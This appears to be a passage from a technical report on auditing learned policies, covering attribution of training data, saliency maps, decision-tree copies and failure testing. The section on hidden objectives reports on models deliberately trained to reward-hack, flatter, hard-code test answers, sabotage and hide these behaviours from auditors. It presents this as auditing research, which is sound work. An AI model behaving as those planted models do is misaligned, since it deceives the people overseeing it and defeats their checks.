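*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways of removing an experience. In replay, the investigator skips the update from that experience and runs the learner through the rest of the original log. In recollection, the investigator skips the same update but lets the changed learner gather new data from then on. Both methods give the same average effect if the learner has no influence on its data.

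Replay can be exact when the policy is a table. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) replayed the training log of a simulated car that had learned by Q-learning. They compared the trained car with versions that either had not learned from bad experiences, such as leaving the road, or had learned from them with the penalties removed. On the full driving task, the trained car reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while the other versions reached it from none.

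The researchers then examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the other versions failed. In 46 cases, removing a few bad experiences, or just their penalties, made the trained car choose the failing version's action. Removing a single experience was often enough. For example, at one junction the car braked and steered left, an action whose value in its table was 6.14 higher than that of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, accelerating straight ahead from the same state had taken the car off the road. Without the update from that experience, the value of accelerating straight ahead was 1.49 higher than that of braking and steering left. With the update but without the penalty, the value of braking and steering left was still 0.48 higher.

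This shows which recorded events the car's current values depend on, but not what the car would have learned without episode 435, because, as Irfan and colleagues note, replay does not model how its exploration would have changed.

### A case where the two answers have opposite signs

Rege proves that replay can get even the direction of an effect wrong. The proof uses a two-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options and receives a reward. Suppose the options are a left and a right route to the loading bay. The left route always earns 1, and the right route earns 1 on nine trips in ten and 0 on the other. The learner starts with a 0.25 probability of going left and makes two trips.

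When a trip earns 1, the update raises the chosen route's logit relative to the other route's. The increase is the learning rate divided by the probability of having chosen that route, so unlikely choices cause larger updates. A trip that earns 0 changes nothing. The first trip goes left and earns 1. With a learning rate of 0.275, this raises the probability of going left to 0.50. The second update uses a learning rate of 1.5. The table shows what can happen on the second trip, with and without the first update.

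| Second trip | Chance, first update kept | Final probability of left | Chance, first update removed | Final probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, earns 1 | 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.25 | 0.993 |
| Right, earns 1 | 0.45 | 0.047 | 0.675 | 0.043 |
| Right, earns 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.25 |

With the first update, the final probability of going left averages 0.523. Replay keeps the original chances of each second trip but uses the final probabilities from the last column, which gives an average of 0.528. Replay therefore wrongly makes the first trip appear to have made the learner slightly less likely to take the better route. Recollection also uses the new chances of each second trip, and the average falls to 0.296, so the first trip made the learner much more likely to take the better route.

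Replay goes wrong because it gives the changed learner a left trip half the time, although that learner would go left only a quarter of the time. The left trip then has a large effect because it was an unlikely choice. Rege also offers an informal explanation in which a reward of zero pushes the learner towards the better option, but in the proof a zero reward causes no update.

### Why more replays do not close the gap

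For a small change in the weight of one experience, Rege splits the true effect into two parts:

$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{recollect}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{I}^{\text{replay}}\mid h\right]+\sum_{c}\dot Q(c\mid h)\,F\big(\theta_{\text{final}}(h,c)\big)$$

Here h is the history up to and including the experience, c is a possible continuation of the log, and F is a measure of the final policy, such as its probability of going left. Q̇ is the rate at which the probability of a continuation changes as the experience gains weight. The first term is the average effect under replay, and the second corrects for the change in future data. The effect of removing the experience entirely splits in a similar way. In the route example, replay contributes +0.0056 and the change in data −0.2322, for a total of −0.2266.

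Rege proves that an investigator cannot, in general, work out the correction by running more replays. This holds even if the investigator knows the original probability of every possible continuation and the final result of replaying each one with the experience at any weight. Two training processes can agree on all of this and still have different true effects.

The proof can be restated with the vehicle. Suppose an engineer inspects the policy after the first update and then chooses a busy or a quiet crossing for the second trip. The final policy depends only on that choice. In the original run, the engineer chooses a busy crossing with probability 0.5. Replaying a busy crossing always gives one final policy and replaying a quiet crossing always gives the other, whatever weight the first experience has.

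But nobody knows how the engineer would have reacted to a different policy. If the vehicle had not learned from its first trip, one engineer would have chosen the busy crossing with probability 0.12 and another with probability 0.88. Learning from that trip therefore made a busy crossing more likely with the first engineer and less likely with the second. The logs and replays are the same for both engineers because the two would have acted differently only in response to a policy that neither saw.

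### When the logs are enough

Rege also proves that logs can be sufficient when the learner affects future data only through its actions. In an ordinary simulator, people in the side aisle may react to the vehicle's movements but not to its parameters. The probability of any continuation then changes only because the policy's action probabilities change. The investigator can correct for this by multiplying each logged continuation by a ratio:

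$$\Lambda=\prod_{s}\frac{\pi_{\text{changed}}(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(a_s\mid x_s)}$$

Here x is what the learner observes at step s and a is the action it takes. In the route example, the ratio is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 for a left trip and 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 for a right trip. Applying these ratios to the original chances in the table gives the chances without the first update, which give the correct answer of 0.296.

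The investigator needs to know the update rule and the action probabilities, and must be able to evaluate the final policy from the logged data. The original run must also have had some chance of producing every continuation that the changed learner could produce, a condition called overlap. A policy that always takes the greedy action can fail this condition, because the changed policy may choose an action that originally had zero probability.

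The result is hard to apply to a long training run. It assumes that the investigator knows the probability distribution of logs, but most investigators have the log of only one run. The ratios for individual actions also multiply, so a few unusual logs can dominate the average. If the changed policy is 1 per cent more likely to take each of 1,000 logged actions, the ratio for the whole log is about 21,000.

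Replay is more accurate when the learning rate is small. For the bandit, Rege shows that the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that both action probabilities stay above some minimum c. With a constant learning rate η, n rounds left and F as the final probability of one option, the bound is:

$$\left|\mathcal{I}^{\text{recollect}}-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{I}^{\text{replay}}\mid h\right]\right|\le\frac{n^2\eta^2}{16c^3}$$

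Halving the learning rate cuts the bound to a quarter, but training for twice as many rounds then returns it to its old value. With c at 0.1, η at 0.001 and 1,000 rounds left, the bound is 62.5, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful about a probability. An investigator therefore cannot assume that replay is accurate just because the learning rate was low.

### Attribution within one round of PPO

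Hu and colleagues avoid the problem of changing data by limiting attribution to one round of PPO. Each round trains on a buffer of records the policy has already collected, so the data are fixed until the next round. The researchers apply TracIn to each record, using one of two targets. The first is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state. The second estimates whether an update improves the return, based on whether it makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

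They used these scores to study how agents learn. In FrozenLake, a small game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, the most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates, some of which rated bad moves as better than average. In a driving simulation, they followed an agent as it learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, largely regardless of the situation. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to the one under study.

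The trips that first taught the vehicle to drive on may not have involved occupied crossings, so the warehouse investigator could miss them by searching only for similar crossings.

Removing harmful records also improved training. Across the test environments, Hu and colleagues needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match standard PPO. When they trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to produce less toxic text, filtering cut the total runtime to about a quarter. Removing records at random gave worse results than standard training, so the gains did not come simply from using less data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also reports that filtering language models' rollouts on reasoning tasks gave better results than standard PPO.

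These gains show that the scores contain useful information about learning, but a score for one round does not show an investigator how a record from round 3 affected an action after round 300. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation, so its scores do not correspond to what would have happened without the record.

### Following an influence across rounds

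Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow the influence of a record through later rounds. They start with the small parameter change that removing the record would cause, and carry it forward one update at a time:

$$\Delta_{\text{next}}=A\,\Delta_{\text{now}}+B\,\Delta_{\text{start of round}}$$

Each Δ is the difference the removal has made to the parameters so far. The matrix A describes how the next update enlarges or shrinks that difference, and the matrix B describes how a changed policy would have collected different data. The researchers call these the optimisation effect and the sampling effect, respectively. The distinction resembles Rege's split between replay and changed data, and calculating B likewise uses the policy's known action probabilities.

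Tracking a record's effect for longer can reverse the judgement of whether it helped or harmed the policy. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some actions that steadied the lander looked harmful at first but improved the policy after several more rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested their estimates against actual retraining on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They removed 100 random sets of 4,096 records each, retrained 32 times without each set, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. That made 9,600 retraining runs per robot, though each run covered only two rounds. The retrained policies collected new data, so the test included the effect of removing records on later data collection.

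The rank correlation between RL-IF's estimates and the measured effects was 0.19 for Ant and 0.22 for HalfCheetah, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. TracIn scored 0.06 and 0.14. RL-IF did better, but its ranking would be weak grounds for blaming any particular set of records. Random variation between the retraining runs also lowers the correlation, so the estimates may be somewhat better than they appear here.

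Leaving out the sampling effect made almost no difference on the two robots. It mattered more in FrozenLake, where the researchers tested removing individual records. The correlation with retraining was 0.69 with the sampling effect and 0.46 without it. The learning rate there was 50 times as high as for the robots, which fits Rege's finding that replay becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises.

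As with the local method, the practical gains were larger than one might expect from the correlations. Filtering records with the version that omits the sampling effect reduced the number of rollouts needed to match standard PPO by an average of 42.8 per cent. Filtering can help even if many individual records are misjudged, as long as the removed records are worse on average, but an investigator who blames an accident on one record needs to be right about that particular record.

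### A planted behaviour with a known cause

An attribution method is easier to judge if the experimenter already knows what caused the behaviour. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A short round of supervised training on ten examples introduced the association, and 1,000 steps of GRPO followed. During the first 200 of these steps, a random half of the rollouts received a bonus reward of 8 if they contained "QZXBT". The rollouts that received the bonus were the known cause, and attribution methods had to find them.

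Nautiyal repeated the experiment with three seeds and published the test programs as BehaviorTrace. After training, the model gave the planted response to 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the test prompts, so even the strength of the behaviour varied widely between seeds.

| Test | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share of top-ranked rollouts, best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
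| Correct share, gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct share expected by chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Separating rollouts by gradient direction (AUC) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Separating rollouts by gradient size (AUC) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Similarity between trigger-word gradient and target | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The first three rows come from scoring whole training steps. The targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking steps by the size of their gradients (second row) did about as well without any information about the planted behaviour. Beating chance therefore doesn't show that the targeted methods worked. Nautiyal explains that GRPO learns only from groups of answers with unequal rewards, and the bonus created such groups. Large gradients therefore marked the steps in which the model was learning something, whether or not it was the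 planted behaviour. Among the early steps that changed the model, every method did about as well as random choice.

Nautiyal then scored individual rollouts, comparing answers to the same prompt with and without the planted word. By this point, 82 to 93 per cent of answers contained the word, so an answer without it was unusual. A simple measure of an answer's probability under the model identified the planted behaviour at least as well as any gradient method.

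After correcting for this, the results depended on the seed. Gradient direction did no better than chance on seed 0, and gradient size did no better than chance on seed 1. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the seed 1 model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An investigator with a single run could have reached either conclusion, and that run's confidence interval would not have shown that the results varied between seeds.

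With all three seeds, the gradient from the planted word alone pointed partly in the same direction as the target. This happened only when the target came from the word's position in real answers; the similarity was close to zero or negative when the target was built by putting the word at the start of an artificial reply. Scoring individual words may therefore work better than scoring whole answers, because the few words that matter contribute only a small part of a whole answer's gradient. However, this result concerns one unusual word, and a behaviour that is spread over a whole answer, such as flattery, may not leave such a clear signal.

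Removing the known cause and retraining gave the clearest results. The share of test prompts that produced the planted response fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Removing equally many other rollouts changed nothing. On seed 0, the model still gave the planted response to about 65 per cent of prompts, because the supervised examples had already taught it the association. These runs used an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus was available throughout training, and predate Nautiyal's checks that each run had started afresh and finished properly.

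The study covers one small model family, one training algorithm and one planted word, and it analyses individual rollouts at a single checkpoint. The logs held only hashes of the training rollouts, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers for that analysis. An investigator tracing a behaviour therefore needs the rollouts as well as their hashes.

### What an investigator can defend

It is easier to trace a behaviour to a faulty reward or a group of experiences than to a single rollout. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of "goblin" mentions. It then compared training outputs that contained words such as "goblin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not.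 In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with these words.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate during training. OpenAI found many examples of the habit in the data for later supervised training, which could have reinforced it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. The comparison is good evidence that the reward encouraged the words, but OpenAI reports no results from retraining the same model without that reward, so the size of the reward's contribution is unknown.

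For the warehouse vehicle, attribution scores can help choose which trips to investigate. The investigator can then return to the last checkpoint before those trips, remove them and let the vehicle collect new data in the simulator. Removing any trip can change the final policy, so the investigator also needs runs that keep all the trips and runs that remove the same number of trips at random. Each kind of run needs several seeds.

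With three seeds, this takes nine training runs. But even if the vehicle drives on after all three runs with the suspected trips and after none of the three without them, that split would occur by chance one time in 20. Ten seeds would take 30 runs, or 60 hours on one machine if each run takes two hours. Testing many experiences separately takes far more runs. Even with a fixed dataset, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs of a small language model to measure the effects of removing 50 examples one at a time.

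Suppose nine of the ten policies trained on all the trips drive on at the occupied crossing. Nine of the ten trained with randomly chosen trips removed also drive on, but only two of the ten trained without the suspected trips do. The investigator can then defend the claim that the suspected trips made the dangerous behaviour much more likely. The report should state the number of runs, what they cost and how much their results varied. It should not claim that the vehicle in the accident would certainly have stopped if its policy had been trained without those trips, because two of the policies trained without them still drive on.

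## Explaining what a trained policy responds to

An investigator who has traced an accident to certain training trips still doesn't know what the vehicle's policy responds to. It may react to the scanner, the distance, or yellow floor markings that happened to appear at busy crossings in training.

Saliency maps and feature scores explain a single action, such as a vehicle driving on at one crossing. Summaries and readable copies describe the whole policy, including its behaviour at crossings nobody has examined. Other methods are used to identify what the policy pursues across many situations, such as a quick delivery whatever the risk. An explanation of one action may not apply to the rest of the policy. For example, the vehicle could respond to the scanner at one crossing and ignore it at every crossing without markings.

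### Scoring the inputs behind one action

A saliency map colours an image by how strongly each region affects the policy's output. In the perturbation version, a program blurs a small region of the policy's input image, runs the policy again and measures how much the action scores change, then repeats this for every other region. Suppose the vehicle has a camera and its logit for slowing down is 2.0. If blurring a person lowers the logit to 0.5 and blurring a rack lowers it to 1.9, the person gets a saliency of 1.5 and the rack 0.1. Other versions calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, or paint over whole objects with the background colour.

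Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that blurring an image changes its pixels but not the situation it depicts. The blurred image may be unlike anything the policy saw in training, so the policy's output on it may mean little.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an output among the policy's inputs. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, apply them to policies that play Atari games. The score of input i is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could become known:

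$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\right]$$

N is the set of n inputs. v(C) is the policy's average output over the states it visits that match the current state on the inputs in C.

These scores can credit an input that the policy ignores. Suppose the vehicle slows down at yellow markings and ignores the scanner. In the recorded runs, 20 per cent of crossings have markings, and the scanner reports "occupied" at exactly those crossings. If neither input is known, the average probability of slowing down is 0.2. At a marked crossing, knowing either input raises it to 1, and knowing the other as well adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each input scores (0.8 + 0)/2, or 0.4, so the scanner gets half the credit. Varying one input at a time would expose the error, but only by giving the policy combinations that never occurred in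 those runs, such as an occupied crossing without markings. Qian and colleagues avoid such combinations because the policy's output on them may be unreliable.

### Changing the scene to test the map

Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps by changing the game. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a popular explanation holds that trained agents aim for tunnels through the wall. The saliency map was bright around a tunnel. If the agent was responding to the tunnel itself, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the bright area faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

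In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. The researchers altered the displayed number in four ways, for example by fixing it or replacing it with random values. The agent's rewards changed, usually because it died early, so the display did influence its behaviour. Yet the score's brightness changed over time in almost the same way as in the normal game. The map identified an input that mattered but did not show how the agent used it.

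The third test concerned enemies in Amidar, which seemed to grow brighter as they approached the player. The researchers measured the distances and then moved the enemies, and found almost no relationship between distance and brightness.

Three tests on two games cannot show that every saliency map is misleading, but researchers had rarely tested their interpretations of these maps. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps, and only three had further or more direct experimental evidence. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

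A weaker check tests whether a map depends on the network's learned parameters. The researcher replaces these parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, and looks for changes in the map. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a check of five perturbation methods. All five produced maps that depended on the learned parameters, though one only slightly. Passing this check doesn't establish that a map gives the right reason.

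Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that verifying an explanation requires independent knowledge of how the system works. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradient-based methods can run on it, and their version matches the reference emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can now compare an explanation of, say, a pixel's colour with the known mechanism that produced it. A method that succeeds there could still fail on a trained policy, because the policy's program is unknown.

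### What people learn from explanations

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations reveal what goal an agent is pursuing. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people game situations with one of four kinds of explanation and asked them which goal the agent had.

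| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Expected from guessing | 25% |

The reward forecast did well mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, because only that agent had negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. People seem to have assumed that an agent would attend to the same things they would if they had its goal.

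Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. More confident answers were more often right with the videos, but less often right with the descriptions of the next action. Ratings of how easy an explanation was to use did not correlate with accuracy. So if operators told a developer's survey that they understood the vehicle, that would be weak evidence that they did.

Some explanations do help. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that people were better at answering questions about how agents work together when they had its new summary than when they had separate graphs of each agent's tasks. Like the videos in the Ms. Pac-Man study, the new summary covered a sequence of behaviour, which is what the questions were about.

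An auditor can test a summary before relying on it. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants read or watch a summary and then choose the matching agent from three videos. If the warehouse's operators cannot match a summary of the vehicle's policy to recordings of its trips, they have learned little from it.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree reaches an action through a series of questions, such as "Is the side aisle occupied?" and "Is the crossing less than three metres away?" Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method for copying a trained network into a tree. It needs the network, estimates of its action values and an environment to run in:

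1. Run the network and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
2. Draw a training set from these records, choosing states more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
4. Run the tree, record the states it visits, and label each one with the action the network would have taken.
5. Add these states to the records and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

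Step 4 matters because a tree that makes a mistake can reach states the network would have avoided, and it needs examples of how to recover. The weight in step 2 is the gap between the network's value for a state and the value of the worst action there:

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

With the original warehouse rewards, driving on at an empty crossing is worth 8.1 and slowing down is worth 6.6, a gap of 1.5. If somebody is about to step out, driving on is worth −45 and slowing down is still worth 6.6, a gap of 51.6. VIPER therefore samples the dangerous state more than 30 times as often, which makes the tree more likely to get it right. On Pong, this weighting produced a tree that played perfectly with 769 nodes (questions and final actions), while an unweighted method needed 7,967.

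Results on other tasks vary widely. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports trees for standard simulated tasks, and the table includes two of these tasks, with tree size limited to 1,024. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied a network that switches connections in a small simulated power grid to prevent overloads.

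| Task | Size of tree | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, VIPER | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Pong, VIPER | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Running robot, VIPER | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| Running robot, 2026 | Limit of 1,024 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot, 2026 | Limit of 1,024 | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Power grid | 199 nodes | 4,530 | 5,584 |

The two running-robot trees copied different networks, so their returns are not directly comparable, but the larger tree lost 4 per cent of its network's return and the smaller one lost 44 per cent. The larger tree has nearly 4,900 possible endings, so an auditor could follow the questions that led to one action but could not keep the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of large VIPER trees.

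Short programs are an alternative to trees. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds and found that none offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

A tree is also only as readable as its inputs. The Pong tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which have obvious meanings. Qian and colleagues start from images, which a neural network reduces to 16 numbers. A question such as "Is feature 7 above 0.3?" is easy to follow but means nothing unless the reader knows what feature 7 represents. Qian and colleagues use a language model to describe the resulting policies in words, and that description would need checking too.

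### Inspecting the copy or running it

The power-grid tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network it copied. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was not fully trained and still chose partly at random, while the tree always took the same action in the same state.

But the tree is a poor explanation of the network. In test states taken from periods when the grid was under stress, the two chose the same action only 78.3 per cent of the time. The network also relied mainly on how heavily the power lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid's elements were connected. An auditor who read the tree to learn about the network would have greatly underestimated how much loading mattered.

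Even close agreement leaves room for important differences. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the policies of simulated drones into trees that chose the same action 97.9 per cent of the time. Over an episode of 200 steps, a tree would still differ from its network about four times. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case limit on the network's probability of an accident:

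$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon$$

H is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. With a collision probability of 0.003 for the tree, the limit is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. This guarantees nothing, because no probability can exceed 1. Simulations were more reassuring. The networks had collisions in 0.2 per cent of episodes, against the 0.3 per cent calculated for the trees, and only 7 per cent of the disagreements happened close to another drone. However, these results apply to the simulated conditions, whereas a limit below 1 would have held for any pattern of disagreement.

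A copy can also have faults of its own. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified Pong game. Like the network, the tree appeared to play perfectly, but an automatic check found that its paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The network did not fail in that case, though it may have failed in others. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one question at the top, a more direct repair than anyone could make in a network.

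An auditor may inspect a readable copy of a policy, but the copy's rules control the vehicle only if the vehicle runs the copy. If the warehouse runs the readable tree, "slow down when the side aisle is occupied" is part of the controller. If it runs the network, the rule only approximates the controller's behaviour, and the few crossings where the tree and network disagree could be those where the side aisle is occupied. Liu's networks had overlapping extracted rules, but their actions on new states did not match, so comparing rules cannot replace comparing behaviour.

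The developer therefore has to choose whether to run the tree or the network. The tree may achieve a lower return, and engineers have to test it as a new policy. Running the network keeps the original performance, but an auditor cannot certify the network by reading the tree and has to report where the two disagree.

### Searching language models for hidden objectives

A language model has too many possible inputs for a small decision tree to copy its behaviour. Auditors can instead look for an objective that would explain that behaviour. Researchers test such searches in auditing games, in which one group trains a model with a hidden objective and others try to find it.

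In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The model had been trained to exploit the supposed biases of its reward model, a form of reward hacking. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the model had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, including that they score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these biases. None of the teams knew the objective beforehand, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

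People cannot play the same game twice without knowing the answer, so Anthropic repeated it with AI investigators, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. The investigators could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity. A single investigator succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts and often became stuck on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42 per cent. The training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the investigators, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

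*Diff Mining* compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. For the Marks model, the words that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that featured in another bias) and "AI", which pointed to the theme all the biases shared. An auditor can make this comparison only if the developer has kept the earlier checkpoint.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much broader test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers or hard-coding the answers to programming tests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

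With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The most effective tool used a second model to write many passages for the target to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Another tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation. With this tool, the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the target had been trained.

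Interpretability tools helped less than they had in Anthropic's experiment. They raised success on some of the easier models, but the best tools that used only the model's text did better. One tool, which altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered success to 22.3 per cent because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. Investigators also did not always use the evidence that tools provided. In the model that hard-coded test answers, one tool found internal features related to competitive programming, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

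The two studies may differ partly because *AuditBench* did not include a tool for searching the training data. The difference also depended on how the researchers had trained the targets. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Average success on that group was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

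These rates don't show how often auditors would find an objective that reinforcement learning produced by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained each behaviour into a model, which may make it easier to find than one that emerges gradually. The scoring also ignored wrong guesses, whereas an auditor of a real model would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing which, if any, were correct.

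An audit's false alarms matter as much as the objectives it misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditor work together to examine five models. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

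### Explanations as evidence of compliance

The main argument for relying on explanations is that they let people find and challenge faults that a fixed set of tests would miss. Operators can question the power-grid tree's rules in terms they already use, and Bastani and colleagues could repair their Pong tree once they saw the fault. In *AuditBench*, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts using conversation alone, and in eight using a tool that separates the model's internal activity into features. These cases support using explanations to find problems, and running a readable policy where it performs well enough.

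The argument against relying on explanations is that a false one can look just as convincing as a true one. Atrey's maps suggested reasons that did not hold when the scene changed, and people in the Ms. Pac-Man study were often confident and wrong. A developer could also try several methods and submit the explanation that looks best. This evidence shows that an auditor cannot accept an explanation as proof that a policy follows a rule. Most of it comes from games and deliberately altered models, so it doesn't show how often explanations mislead auditors of working systems.

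Requiring explanations, as aviation schemes do, is compatible with both sets of evidence, provided that developers also have to test them. Suppose the warehouse developer submits a saliency map and says that the vehicle slows down because of the scanner. The auditor can test this claim by changing the scanner reading from "clear" to "occupied" while keeping the speed, distance and floor markings the same. If the vehicle does not slow down, the explanation is wrong for that crossing. If it does, the auditor should repeat the test at crossings without markings, where the scanner is the only warning.

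## What testing can establish

Changing the scanner reading at a few crossings shows how the vehicle responds at those crossings. A test campaign runs the frozen policy through thousands of episodes and counts the failures. The count estimates how often the policy fails when situations occur in the same proportions as in the tests.

The mix of situations therefore matters as much as the number of runs. In an earlier example, a vehicle that always drove on had near misses at 0.5 per cent of quiet crossings and 5 per cent of busy ones. Its overall near-miss rate is 1.4 per cent if a fifth of the test crossings are busy, and 2.75 per cent if half are. Both figures are correct, so a test report has to state the mix.

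Testers also need a definition of failure that doesn't depend on the reward. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) separates functional faults, where the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, where it earns less than it should. A car that ignores a stop sign to arrive sooner commits a functional fault and earns a higher reward, so a good average return can hide the fault.

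### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose a policy fails in a random episode with probability p. If the episodes are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean episodes, a tester can reject every value of p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The largest value that remains is the 95 per cent upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

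Testing 3,000 episodes without a failure supports a claim that the policy fails at most once in 1,000 episodes. A claim of one in a million needs about three million such episodes. At 30 seconds each, these would take one vehicle almost three years of continuous driving. The weaker claim may not be good enough, since a vehicle that makes 500 crossings a day and fails once in 1,000 would fail every other day on average.

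One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so 3,000 episodes with a single failure support a limit of only one in 630. Developers therefore have an incentive to keep testing new candidates until one has no failures. If 20 checkpoints each fail on average once in 1,000 episodes and each gets 3,000 runs, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will have no failures, so an auditor needs the results for all 20.

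The limit also applies only to the whole mix of episodes. If the side aisle was occupied in 30 of the 3,000 episodes, the limit for occupied crossings is 9.5 per cent. The limit also holds only if the testers notice every failure. If their cameras record only half of the near misses, the limit doubles.

### When clean runs count for less

Test episodes are often less independent than they look. A developer might run 30 trips in each of 100 simulated warehouses. If the layout alone determines whether the vehicle fails, the 3,000 trips count as only 100 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent.

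A policy's behaviour can also create situations that the test campaign left out. Each test trip might start with an empty aisle behind the vehicle. In use, a cautious vehicle may cause a queue of carts to build up behind it, and workers who learn that it always stops may begin to step out in front of it. Running more short, separate trips would not produce either situation.

Finally, the count of clean episodes applies only to the checkpoint tested. Because of policy churn, it returns to zero after even one further update. A release gate can specify how much of the test campaign the developer must repeat after an update.

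### Searching for rare failures
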